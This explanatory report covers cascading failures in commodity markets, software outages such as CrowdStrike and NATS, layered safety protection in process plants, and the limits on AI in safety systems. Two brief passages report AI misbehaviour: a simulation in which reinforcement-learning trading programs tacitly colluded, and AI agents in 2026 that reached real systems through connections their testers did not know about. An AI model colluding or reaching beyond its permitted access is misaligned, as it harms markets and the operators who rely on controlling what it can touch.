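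Scott Irwin and Dwight Sanders tested Masters's claim in *Testing the Masters Hypothesis in Commodity Futures Markets* (2012). Across 19 markets, they found very little evidence that index funds' positions affected returns or volatility. Their main data were quarterly and covered only a few years, so the test could have missed modest or brief effects. Fernandez-Perez and colleagues used daily data on the largest US oil fund and found no effect on the price or volatility of WTI futures, including the contract whose price went negative.

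The sceptics have the better case on 2008. Furtuna and colleagues link that year's oil price surge to rising demand and stagnant supply, and rice, which was in neither main index, had one of the sharpest price rises. Tang and Xiong's result is still relevant to cascades, because investors who sell a whole basket of commodities at once could push down oil, wheat and copper together. This would be a common-cause disturbance in markets that are otherwise largely independent.

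Direct evidence about trading programs that learn is scarce for commodity markets. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a general financial market in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). Without communicating, programs trained by reinforcement learning came to trade less aggressively than they would have if they were competing, which raised their profits and made prices less informative. A simulation cannot show how likely this is in a real commodity market, but if it happened there, it would matter more for supply than a flash crash, because the distortion could last for months without anyone noticing.

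### How governments made the rice shortage worse

A price shock can last much longer if governments react to it. The rice crisis of 2008 began without a major crop failure. India restricted exports of ordinary rice in late 2007 to protect its consumers, and Vietnam and other exporters also imposed limits. The Philippines, the largest importer, then bought huge quantities at rising prices to secure its supply. Households and traders also hoarded rice. The price of Thai rice rose from under $400 a tonne in January 2008 to around $1,000 by late April.

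Rice was especially vulnerable because countries eat most of what they grow. They traded only about 30 million of the roughly 430 million tonnes produced that year. An export cut of 3 million tonnes would equal 0.7% of the world's crop but 10% of the rice available to importers.

Will Martin and Kym Anderson estimated in *Export Restrictions and Price Insulation During Commodity Price Booms* (2012) that government measures to shield domestic consumers caused about 45% of the increase in the world rice price. Each measure made sense to the country that adopted it, but together they raised the price for importers. No software was involved, but the same pattern occurred when Dutch batteries all corrected one imbalance.

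Tom Slayton's *Rice Crisis Forensics* (2009) describes how the panic ended. Japan held a large stock of imported rice that it had little use for. Once traders learned in May that Japan might sell some of it, the price began to fall, before any of that rice had left the country.

Governments could turn a short software failure into a long shortage in the same way. If trading programs caused wheat prices to spike for several days, an exchange could cancel the trades, but a government that had banned exports might be slow to lift the ban. India's ban on ordinary rice exports lasted until 2011. No trading error seems to have set off such a ban, and officials would probably look at harvests and stocks first. The risk is greatest when stocks are already low and a false price looks believable.

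### What stops a market failure from spreading

Trading halts work best when a price has moved by mistake, because they give people time to notice and place sensible orders. They are less useful when traders have a strong reason to close their positions. On 20 April 2020, automatic two-minute halts interrupted trading in the May oil contract more than 30 times, according to the CFTC, but the price kept falling because there was still nowhere to store the oil.

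Price limits last longer. After the nickel crisis, the LME introduced a daily limit of 15%, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2025). At that rate, a price would take eight trading days to triple. Companies would have more time to raise cash, but a trader who wanted to leave the market might find nobody willing to trade at the permitted price.

Position limits restrict how many contracts one trader can hold, so a single company's difficulties are less likely to move the whole market. They work only if the exchange or regulator can see the positions. The LME lacked reports on large private contracts in 2022 but now collects them weekly.

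Cancelling trades can undo a price that should never have existed, but it also takes profits from people who traded in good faith. The investment firms Elliott and Jane Street challenged the LME's cancellation in court and lost, according to Macfarlanes. An exchange has to act quickly because cancellation cannot reverse decisions about physical operations that companies have already based on the price.

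Emergency credit keeps sound companies operating until prices fall or customers pay. The FSB has also urged commodity traders to hold more assets they can quickly turn into cash and to test whether they could survive large margin calls, according to Global Trade Review's *FSB fires warning to commodity traders over liquidity risks*. Cash reserves are more dependable than a government rescue because margin is usually due the next morning and a rescue may take several days to arrange.

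Physical stocks protect consumers even if all the financial safeguards fail. A country with two months of grain in its warehouses can wait out an eight-day market closure if it can still move the grain to mills and shops.

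## Can a software or cloud outage stop transport, hospitals and deliveries?

Software outages have grounded flights, disrupted hospitals and emptied shop shelves even though the aircraft, scanners and lorries still worked. Most of the disruption ended within hours or days because staff could work by hand, shops had stock, or engineers could undo the fault. The causes included both accidents and attacks. None of the outages involved many AI agents failing together through markets or online platforms, although driverless taxis in San Francisco got in one another's way.

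### Why a working lorry stays in the yard

A loaded lorry with a full tank can't make its delivery if nobody knows where to send it. Warehouse staff need an order before they can pick the goods, the driver needs a route, and the shop needs a record of what has arrived. A nurse has to confirm a patient's identity and allergies before giving a drug, and an airline has to know which crews have had enough rest to fly legally. Most large organisations now manage this information with software, and many buy that software from the same few suppliers.

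Sharing software changes the pattern of failures even if the average number stays the same. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each lose their computers for one day in every 1,000. If the failures are independent, about one hospital has a problem on a typical day, and its neighbours can take its patients. If one faulty update causes all the failures, no hospital has a problem for almost three years, and then every hospital loses its computers on the same day.

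### The CrowdStrike update

The clearest accidental case began at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a small file listing suspicious behaviour for its Falcon software to look for. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, but millions of computers had already crashed. Microsoft put the total at 8.5 million Windows systems, according to Techzine's *CrowdStrike licks its wounds after catastrophic update*. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but CrowdStrike's customers included many airlines, banks and hospitals.

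CrowdStrike's checking tool was designed on the assumption that the software on each computer would supply 21 pieces of information, but that software supplied only 20 (The Hacker News, 2024). Earlier files had never needed the 21st, so the error had gone unnoticed. When the new file did need it, Falcon tried to read it from a part of memory that it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed.

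Withdrawing the file did not help computers that were already crashing at every startup. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes how staff generally had to repair them one at a time. At ten minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take about 1.4 million hours of work. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were online ten days later. That figure includes computers that never crashed, but the number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was nearly complete.

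Airlines cancelled thousands of flights worldwide, and after repairing their computers they still had to get crews and aircraft back to where they were needed. Delta alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days because its crew-scheduling software could not process so many changes fast enough. Other large US airlines recovered sooner.

Tully and colleagues repeatedly checked whether internet services at 2,232 US hospitals responded, and found disruptions at 759 (34%). Among the 1,098 services that went down, 239 dealt directly with patients, including systems for viewing medical images and monitoring unborn babies. Of the outages they timed by scanning hospital networks, about 58% ended within six hours and about 8% lasted more than two days.

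The study did not measure deaths or injuries. It also could not confirm the cause at each hospital, and Microsoft's cloud had a separate outage in the central US that night. The timing is still strong evidence that CrowdStrike caused much of the disruption. One of the study's two methods, which checked connections to patient records, found 128 outages that day, compared with an average of six a day in the previous two weeks.

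### Seven disruptions compared

| Case | How it began | How long it lasted | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Attack on business computers | Pipeline closed for five days | Thousands of US filling stations ran out of fuel |
| British air traffic control, August 2023 | Accident | Flight limits for seven hours, delays for days | Over 700,000 people affected |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Accident | Mostly hours to days | Cancelled flights, disrupted hospitals |
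| UNFI, June 2025 | Attack on business computers | About three weeks | Gaps on grocery shelves |
| Amazon's cloud, October 2025 | Accident | About 14.5 hours | Mostly digital, some warehouse work stopped |
| San Francisco taxis, December 2025 | Power cut | About a day | Stalled cars blocked streets |
| PHP flaws, October 2026 | Precaution against attacks | Hours to days | Suspended bookings and emergency alerts |

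### A backup with the same fault

British air traffic control had a backup computer for flight plans, but it ran the same software as the main one. On 28 August 2023, both received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The code DVL stood for two places on or near the route, Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France. The software confused them and calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace before entering it.

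The main computer shut down to avoid passing corrupt data to controllers. The spare took over, read the same flight plan and shut down too. The sequence took about 20 seconds, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). This combination had not occurred in the more than 15 million plans the software had already processed.

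Staff could enter only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, compared with the usual 700 to 800 at busy times. They gave priority to aircraft already in the air, and the authorities cut the number of permitted flights to 30 an hour at the lowest point. The review found no safety incidents directly caused by the failure. Aviation News Online reports that cancellations affected 300,000 people, delays of over three hours affected another 95,000, and shorter delays affected a further 300,000.

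Finding the right expert took most of the repair time. It was a public holiday, and an on-call engineer needed an hour and a half to reach the site. Staff waited more than four hours before contacting the manufacturer, which found a solution in about 30 minutes.

### Two programs at Amazon

The Amazon outage of October 2025 is closer to an emergent failure, because it came from two ordinary automated programs interfering with each other. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how they emptied an entry in the internet's address system, which tells computers where to find a service:

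1. Amazon ran three copies of a program that updated the addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other services use.
2. One copy fell behind while applying an old list of addresses.
3. A second copy applied a newer list and began deleting old ones.
4. The slow copy then replaced the new list with its old one.
5. The second copy deleted that old list, which was now the one in use.

DynamoDB no longer had an address, and none of the copies could restore it. Staff restored it by hand after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the outage lasted another 12 hours. A program that managed Amazon's servers had to renew contact with a huge number of them at once. The renewals took so long that they expired before they finished, and the program started them again. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system.

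Servers that were already running mostly kept working, which limited the damage. The messaging service Signal went down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*, and callers to some companies' helplines heard busy tones. Workers at some Amazon warehouses said they had to wait in break rooms because internal systems were down.

### Driverless taxis waiting for people

In San Francisco, the failure spread in the opposite direction, from physical infrastructure to AI and then to street traffic. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of the city and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes sent staff requests to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and these arrived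 faster than staff could answer them.

Queues like this grow quickly. If staff can answer 50 requests a minute and 100 arrive each minute, 1,500 are waiting after half an hour. The next car to request help then waits 30 minutes, probably in the middle of a junction.

More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled, trains stopped and an ambulance got stuck, according to Local News Matters. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and emergency workers waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

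Some of the taxis also blocked other taxis, according to Stanford CIS, so clearing the street could mean moving particular cars first. Of these cases, this one comes closest to harmful interaction among AI agents, but it was a traffic jam among one company's cars and it began with a power cut.

Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional power outage so that cars don't need to ask for help at dark traffic lights, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should prevent another queue of requests, but it also removes a human check, and a mistaken message could affect every car at once.

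### When the defence causes the interruption

Colonial Pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. In May 2021, criminals locked some of its business computers and demanded a ransom. The company shut down the pipeline to stop the attack from reaching the systems that control it. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, which made the resulting fuel shortage worse.

UNFI, a distributor that supplies Whole Foods and thousands of other US grocery shops, also took systems offline after discovering an intrusion in June 2025. It estimated that it would lose $350 million to $400 million in sales because of the incident, equal to four to five days of its normal sales of about $31 billion a year. The disruption lasted about three weeks, so UNFI apparently still delivered most of its usual goods during that time.

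The response to the PHP flaws was much broader, and most organisations that shut down services had not been hacked. PHP is a programming language used by an estimated 70% of web systems, according to News On Japan's *PHP Security Flaw Forces Shutdowns Across Japan, Including Takaichi's Website*. On 21 October 2026, its developers released fixes for two serious flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI. Alion (2026) reports from Taiwan that security agencies in several countries advised organisations to consider going offline if they could not install the fixes immediately.

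The Japanese mobile operator SoftBank suspended its emergency alerts, according to AsiaOne's *Japan to simulate cyberattacks as PHP flaws roil global internet* (2026). Its customers went without earthquake and tsunami warnings from the service for nearly 51 hours, based on the times in a Japanese news report (Akinai, 2026). Other disaster alerts took longer to return. SoftBank's rival NTT Docomo suspended evacuation notices but kept earthquake alerts running, according to the Japanese news site Keitai Watch (2026). An operator can contain a failure much better if it can switch off one type of alert without the others.

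Transport companies mostly lost information and booking services. Qian (2026) reports for the Xinhua news agency that JR West took about 60 websites offline and that JR Shikoku passengers could not check train times online. The trains apparently kept running, and Japan's banking association had found no effect on payments between banks.

It is hard to judge whether so many shutdowns were necessary. *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attack by 22 October, despite millions of attempts. But one researcher's team had built a working attack in less than a day, and the shutdowns may have prevented some break-ins. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* later reported successful attacks.

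People made the decisions, but they all received the same warning at about the same time, so their response was a form of herding. AI may make such episodes more common by finding old flaws in widely used software faster than organisations can fix them.

### What kept the harm limited

Stocks and manual work protect customers best in combination. A simple formula gives the time until a shop or filling station runs out:

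days until empty = stock / (demand − deliveries)

If a shop has enough stock for five days of normal sales and deliveries stop, its shelves are empty after five days. If manual ordering keeps deliveries at 60% of normal, the stock lasts 12.5 days. But if worried customers also buy twice as much as usual, it lasts only 3.6 days, so panic buying can cancel out the benefit of manual ordering. Fuel is especially vulnerable because drivers can all fill up on the same day.

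Releasing the update in stages would have prevented most of the CrowdStrike crashes. If the company had first sent the file to 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, and the fault would have been obvious within minutes. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files. But a security company has to weigh the risk of a bad update against that of leaving customers exposed for another hour to flaws like those in PHP, which attackers were already trying to use.

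Alternative suppliers and backup data also helped. Airlines that did not use CrowdStrike could keep flying, and Amazon customers with copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them.

The length of an outage also depends on whether it was an accident. Hospitals spend an average of more than 24 days on manual procedures after a successful cyberattack, according to a figure cited in *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a viewpoint article on the CrowdStrike incident. Most hospitals in the CrowdStrike study recovered far sooner. An accidental fault usually has a known fix, but after an attack, staff must work out which computers they can still trust.

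### Are these buffers shrinking?

US retailers held stock worth roughly 1.6 months of sales in the early 1990s and about 1.3 months in 2025, according to Census Bureau figures. The decline began decades before AI agents, and stocks were even lower relative to sales during the shortages of 2021. The figures also include cars and furniture, so we can't tell from them how long a supermarket's fresh food would last.

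The evidence on switching to manual work is less systematic. Tully and colleagues warn that hospitals are often poorly prepared to work without computers, which makes medical errors more likely. In British air traffic control, the obstacle is cost. NATS, which runs the service, estimated that replacing 80% of the software's capacity by hand would take about 200 more staff and £10.75 million a year. The 2023 failure cost an estimated £75 million to £100 million in total. Even if the extra staff had prevented that whole loss, they would pay for themselves only if such a failure happened at least once every seven to nine years. NATS also expected more data-entry errors, and the review panel agreed that the expense was not justified.

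This reasoning makes sense for each organisation, but it leaves many of them without a manual fallback when a shared program fails. AI agents could make this problem worse if companies cut the staff who know how to place orders or plan routes by telephone.

### Purchasing agents and shared models

Companies already use AI agents in purchasing. In a trial that began in 2021, Walmart used Pactum's negotiating software to reach deals with 64% of the 89 suppliers it approached. An outage of this software would delay new contracts, but goods could continue to arrive under the old ones. An outage of an agent that places daily orders or sends out lorries would affect deliveries much sooner.

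There seems to be no public count of how many ordering and dispatch systems depend on each AI model. Model providers do have outages. On 10 June 2025, a faulty update disrupted ChatGPT and the service that connects other companies' software to OpenAI's models for much of the day, with no known effect on hospitals or deliveries. This is only mildly reassuring, because companies have given AI agents more work since then.

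Alternative suppliers would be less useful as backups if they relied on the same AI model. Suppose a shop has two distributors, and each cannot take orders on 1% of days. If their failures are independent, both are unavailable on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If half of each distributor's failures come from the shared model, both are unavailable on nearly two days a year.

The agents could also make a shortage worse while working normally. If one distributor failed, thousands of purchasing agents might place the same emergency order with each of several others to improve the chance that at least one would deliver. The remaining distributors would receive orders for several times the real demand and might start rationing goods that were not scarce. No such episode is known.

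A buyer may not know that two suppliers share a model. During the PHP shutdowns, Takayuki Sugiura of the Japan Hackers Association warned that organisations could be relying on PHP without knowing it, because outside contractors ran their systems. Amazon's outage exposed a similar dependence within one company. Some customers in every region could not use their normal logins to query a database service for about an hour and a half, because the service relied on a login function in Virginia. A company that pays for a second AI model as a backup would need to check where that model runs as well as who makes it.

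## What stops a wrong command from damaging a plant?

A wrong command usually has to get past several layers of protection before it can burst a vessel or start a fire, and the last layers contain no software. This protection fails when designers remove a layer, staff neglect several, or a single fault disables more than one. The layers protect a plant largely by shutting it down, so the same fault at many plants could interrupt supply even if the layers prevented explosions.

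### The layers around a reactor vessel

Suppose two liquids react in a steel vessel and give off heat. A pump adds one of them slowly while water cools the outside. If a program runs the pump too fast or closes the cooling valve, the temperature and pressure rise. In this invented but typical arrangement, the vessel normally operates at 10 bar, about ten times atmospheric pressure, and its design limit is 16 bar:

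| Layer | What happens | Acts at | Needs software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control | The controller slows the pump and increases cooling | about 10 bar | Yes |
| Alarm and operator | An operator stops the feed | 12 bar | Usually, for the alarm |
| Safety instrumented system | A separate controller closes a shutdown valve | 14 bar | Usually |
| Hardwired interlock | A pressure switch cuts power to the pump | 15 bar | No |
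| Relief valve | The pressure pushes the valve open against a spring | 16 bar | No |

The program in the safety instrumented system can be as short as "if the pressure exceeds 14 bar, close the valve". The system needs its own sensors, because a faulty shared sensor would give wrong readings to both it and the ordinary control system. The shutdown valve typically needs power to stay open, so it closes if the cable is cut.

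A hardwired interlock is a fixed circuit or mechanical part that blocks a dangerous action. No message can change it, and a technician has to use a tool to raise its limit. This makes it inconvenient to operate but very hard for a faulty program to bypass.

Relief valves help only if they can release gas as fast as the reaction produces it. At T2 Laboratories in Florida in 2007, cooling failed and a runaway reaction built up pressure faster than the relief system could release it. The explosion killed four people. Each layer of protection guards against a particular danger, so a command that slowly wears out a pump might not trigger any of them.

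### The four integrity levels

Two international standards govern most of these systems. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries and chemical works. A company first works out how much protection it needs against a given danger, then gives each function of the safety instrumented system a safety integrity level:

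| Level | Average probability of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

A safety system can be broken for months without anyone noticing, because it normally has nothing to do. Periodic tests reveal such hidden failures, and a simple formula connects the testing to the level:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2

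Here λ is the rate of dangerous hidden failures and T is the time between tests. The probability that the system is broken is zero just after a successful test and rises almost in a straight line to λT just before the next one, so the average is about λT/2.

Suppose the sensor, controller and valve together have one dangerous failure per million hours, or about one in 114 years. If they are tested every year (8,760 hours), the average probability that they will fail when needed is 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0044, which is within level 2. Monthly tests would reduce it to about 0.0004, within level 3.

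The formula covers only random failures of equipment. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from two international standards bodies, describes how software shifted attention to systematic failures, which come from mistakes in design and development. A programming error is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur. The standards therefore also set requirements for how companies design and check these systems, and a system cannot earn a level through a good value of λ alone.

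### Why a second copy helps less than it seems

If the company installs a second, identical safety system and either one can stop the reaction, protection is lost only when both fail. If their failures were independent, the average probability that both would be out of action at once would be (λT)² / 3, or about 0.000026. That is 170 times lower than the probability for a single system and within level 4.

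But identical systems are prone to common-cause failures, for instance if both have a type of valve that tends to block or a technician makes the same mistake twice. If 5% of failures have a shared cause, these alone contribute:

0.05 × 0.0044 = 0.00022

Adding the independent failures gives about 0.00024, 18 times better than one system and within level 3. A third or fourth copy would hardly help, because the shared causes would remain. Equipment of a different type from a different maker usually helps more. The same applies to software, because two copies of one program normally contain the same errors. In British air traffic control, for example, the main and backup computers both rejected the same flight plan.

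### Multiplying the layers

Engineers combine the layers in a layers-of-protection analysis. They estimate how often a dangerous condition will arise, then multiply by the probability that each layer fails. For the reactor vessel, leaving out the hardwired interlock:

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Control fails and the pressure rises | 0.1 a year |
| The operator fails to respond to the alarm | 0.1 |
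| The safety instrumented system fails | 0.0044 |
| The relief valve fails | 0.01 |
| The vessel bursts | about 0.0000004 a year |

This is about once in 2.3 million years. The figure is calculated from inputs that software agents could undermine, and it assumes that the layers fail independently, which agents could also undermine.

First, software could create dangerous conditions much more often. One ISO/IEC example of AI that affects safety indirectly is a technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. If an AI agent that kept experimenting with set-points caused 50 pressure rises a year instead of one every ten years, the same multiplication would give 0.0002 bursts a year, or about one every 4,500 years.

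That multiplication is no longer quite right, because about five pressure rises a year would now get past the operators. The safety system breaks only about 0.0088 times a year, and staff would probably discover the fault at the first pressure rise it failed to stop. If they repaired it then, the vessel would burst about once in 11,000 years, still 200 times as often as in the original estimate. For systems that must act more than once a year, IEC 61508 uses failures per hour instead of failures per demand. By that measure, the same equipment would drop from level 2 to level 1.

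Second, one fault could affect several layers. Suppose that in just 1% of cases, whatever disrupts ordinary control also silences the alarm and disables the safety system. Only the relief valve would then be left:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year

That rare shared fault alone makes a burst 23 times as likely as the original estimate. It would be easy to miss because each layer could still pass its own test. An agent with permission to change set-points, alarm limits and safety settings could cause such a fault, and so could a person using the same account.

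### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine is the best-known case of designers replacing physical protection with software. It gave six people massive overdoses of radiation between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of them died. The machine could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it made by aiming a much stronger beam at a metal target. Patients were in danger if it fired the strong beam when the target was not in place.

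Models before the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had hardware to stop a wrong command from causing harm. Their computers only added convenience to machines that could work without them (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*). SEBoK's *Medical Radiation* reports that the manufacturer removed most of the hardware safety mechanisms from the Therac-25 and relied more on software, some of it reused from earlier models.

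The reused software had a safe record partly because of the hardware around it. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, notes that the flaws that killed people were not dangerous on the older Therac-20. One flaw could leave the machine in the wrong state if an operator corrected an entry quickly, but on the Therac-20 this only blew fuses.

A company that lets an AI system control a plant could also wrongly conclude that the system is safe because there have been no accidents. Two years without an accident might mean that it is safe, or that interlocks have repeatedly stopped it from doing harm. The company would need to count how often the interlocks acted to tell the difference.

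Leveson also objects to using probabilities for software at all. In every software-related accident she has studied, someone had produced a risk assessment showing that it would not happen. This evidence is limited, because accident investigators rarely see the plants where such an assessment turned out to be right. Her objection is still sound, because engineers can measure how often valves stick but cannot count a program's undiscovered errors. She adds that nearly all software accidents come from flawed requirements, where the program does exactly what its designers specified. The calculation for the reactor vessel is therefore most trustworthy for the relief valve and least trustworthy for anything that depends on complex software.

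### Buncefield

The Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, had two defences against overfilling a tank, and both failed on 11 December 2005. *Buncefield*, a report by Britain's regulators of major industrial hazards (the COMAH Competent Authority), shows how poor maintenance can remove several layers of protection without anyone realising.

Petrol was flowing into Tank 912, which held 6 million litres, when its gauge stuck at 03:05. The tank's three alarms for rising fuel levels all relied on that gauge, so none sounded.

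The second defence was a separate switch that should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines. It had a lever for testing and needed a padlock to hold that lever in the working position. The installers apparently thought the padlock only prevented tampering and left it off. After a test, the lever could stay in, or fall into, a position that disabled the switch.

The tank began to overflow at 05:37. More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped, and the vapour spread into a cloud about 360 metres across. The cloud exploded just after 06:01, probably when a fire pump started, and the fire lasted five days. More than 40 people were injured but nobody died, partly because the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet early on a Sunday.

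Both calculations for the reactor vessel would have been badly wrong at Buncefield. The formula λT / 2 assumes that each test leaves the equipment working, but a test there could disable it, so more frequent testing would not have helped. The gauge had also stuck 14 times in a little over three months, a rate of about 50 a year. Not every failure endangered the tank. Staff often freed the gauge without recording the fault, and the operations manager did not know how often it stuck.

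Staff had few other ways to notice or stop the overflow. They could view only one tank fully on the screen at a time. A red emergency stop button on the display did nothing because nobody had connected it. The supervisors did not know that the flow into the depot from one pipeline had risen from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour, and they could not shut that pipeline from their own control room.

Even physical barriers need maintenance to work. The walls around the tanks at Buncefield should have contained spilled liquid, but several leaked at the joints and where pipes passed through them. Fuel and firefighting chemicals reached the groundwater. HSE's *Buncefield response* reports that courts convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs.

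Buncefield involved no AI or wrong command. It is most relevant to software agents because the switch was a standard product, so the same misunderstanding about its padlock could have disabled the last automatic defence at many depots. Nobody would have known until a tank overfilled. HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* told other companies to check switches from the same maker, and HSE later extended the warning to more models.

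### Keeping the networks apart

The layers stay independent only if one message cannot reach them all, so plants try to separate their business computers from the control system, and the control system from the safety system. In a common design, the control system sends production data to a server in a buffer zone, and office staff read it there. Firewalls block most other traffic, but they are software too, and a wrong setting can let that traffic through.

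A one-way gateway is stricter. It has a light transmitter on the plant side and only a receiver on the office side, so data can leave the plant but nothing can travel back through it, whatever the software at either end does. The gateway cannot protect against a forgotten second connection, an engineer's infected laptop, or a person who reads bad advice on an office screen and acts on it in the control room.

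Remote access has weakened this separation. Suppliers connect to diagnose faults, engineers log in from home, and cloud services compare equipment across many sites. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing based on research by Tim Roxey and discussions with control-system suppliers, describes suppliers that collect data covering thousands of operating hours and let staff query it through a generative AI model.

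A one-way gateway is enough for that arrangement if the answers go only to people. A cloud service that sends new set-points back to the plant needs a return path, as do remote repairs and software updates.

Companies may also connect the safety system to the control system, because shared screens and engineering tools are cheaper and easier to use. In 2017, attackers compromised a safety system at a petrochemical plant, so companies cannot assume that attackers can't reach theirs. In 2026, AI agents reached real systems through connections their testers did not know about, which is another reason for companies to test whether the two systems are separate rather than rely on a network diagram.

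### Should AI be part of a safety system?

Current standards leave little room for learned models in safety functions, and some forbid AI there outright. The ISO/IEC report, which the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) has adopted unchanged, sorts AI technology into three classes:

1. Class I technology can meet existing safety standards. A simple formula with parameters chosen by an engineer may qualify.
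2. Class II technology cannot fully meet them, but additional tests and design measures can make up the difference.
3. Class III technology has no known set of methods that would reduce the risk enough.

Deep learning models are likely to be in class II or III. A company can still use a class III model elsewhere in a plant if the model is separated well enough that it cannot affect the safety function.

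IEC 61508 is about to adopt these classes. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1* includes class I, and class II if developers meet the extra requirements in a companion specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. BSI's draft scope for the software part also mentions class III, but the wording leaves unclear how the standard would apply. Voting on the new edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The companion specification may take longer, as its collection of worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft in April.

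The suppliers' briefing proposes a different limit. It would ban generative AI from acting without human approval in the most critical systems but accept machine learning there, even in advanced safety instrumented systems. The reason it gives is that machine learning can be deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. The briefing is not an official position of the International Society of Automation, which hosted the working group.

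Determinism is a weak basis for this distinction because a neural network can give the same wrong answer every time, and engineers may be unable to find the inputs that cause it. The briefing also says that machine learning systems can change as they operate, which would make earlier tests less relevant. ISO/IEC is stricter and accepts only models that have stopped learning before they enter service, unless the models are fully separated from the safety function.

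Learned models are hard to certify by testing. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in N demands, testers need about 3N trials with no failures. Reaching level 2 would take about 300 trials, level 3 about 3,000 and level 4 about 30,000. Each trial has to resemble a real emergency, and plants have few of those to learn from. A retrained model might need a new set of trials. By contrast, engineers can examine the whole design of a pressure switch and see what it will do.

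A reactor vessel's safety function would also gain little from AI. It compares one pressure with one limit, and a learned model would add complexity without improving that comparison. The case for AI is stronger where no simple sensor can detect the danger, such as when a person walks too close to a robot. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, expect AI inside safety instrumented systems only in rare cases. They describe a design in which a separate supervisor checks the AI's output and can switch to a simple backup. They see more use for AI in supporting work, such as analysing past failures or checking a hazard study for conflicting assumptions.

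A sensible compromise is to let a learned model request a shutdown but never prevent one. The vessel would then keep its existing protection even if the model were useless. The drawback would be false alarms, and if many plants used the same model, the same error might shut them all down.

### When every plant shuts down safely

Suppose a faulty cloud service creates the same dangerous condition at 1,000 plants with the protection in the worked example. If the remaining layers fail independently, the outcome would be roughly:

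| Outcome | Expected number of plants |
|---|---|
| Operators bring the pressure down | 900 |
| The safety system shuts the plant down | about 99.6 |
| The relief valve has to open and does | about 0.4 |
| The vessel bursts | about 0.004 |

The chance of even one vessel bursting would be only about 0.4%, but about 100 plants would stop producing on the same day. That would be an excellent result for the plants' workers, but the shutdowns could cause serious problems for people who depend on the plants for fuel or water-treatment chemicals.

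Simultaneous shutdowns have happened without any software fault. In February 2021, extreme cold and power cuts in Texas stopped most US production of ethylene, a raw material for plastics. Some plants took weeks to restart, and manufacturers were short of plastics for months. Shutdowns affect a power grid much faster because it has no stock to draw on. When Spanish generators disconnected to protect themselves, they helped cause a blackout across the Iberian Peninsula.

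Safety standards do little to prevent many plants from shutting down at once. IEC 61508 mainly covers harm to people and the environment, although companies can also use it to limit economic losses. A company can comply fully by shutting down its plant whenever something looks wrong, even if all its competitors are doing the same.

Some plants could avoid a full shutdown by rejecting outside instructions and continuing on local control at their last safe settings. This works if the plant detects a bad set-point from a cloud service early, but not once the pressure is close to the limit. Service providers could also reduce the number of plants affected by releasing new software in stages, as CrowdStrike now does.

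## What does the law let software decide in nuclear plants and on power grids?

In US nuclear plants, software may shut a reactor down automatically, but only licensed people may work its controls. North American grid control rooms must employ certified operators. Most of these rules do not mention AI but limit it indirectly, through requirements on staffing, independence and testing that regulators wrote for people and conventional equipment. Most of the official documents that address AI are advisory. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, whose rules for infrastructure start in December 2027.

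### Operators and protection systems in US reactors

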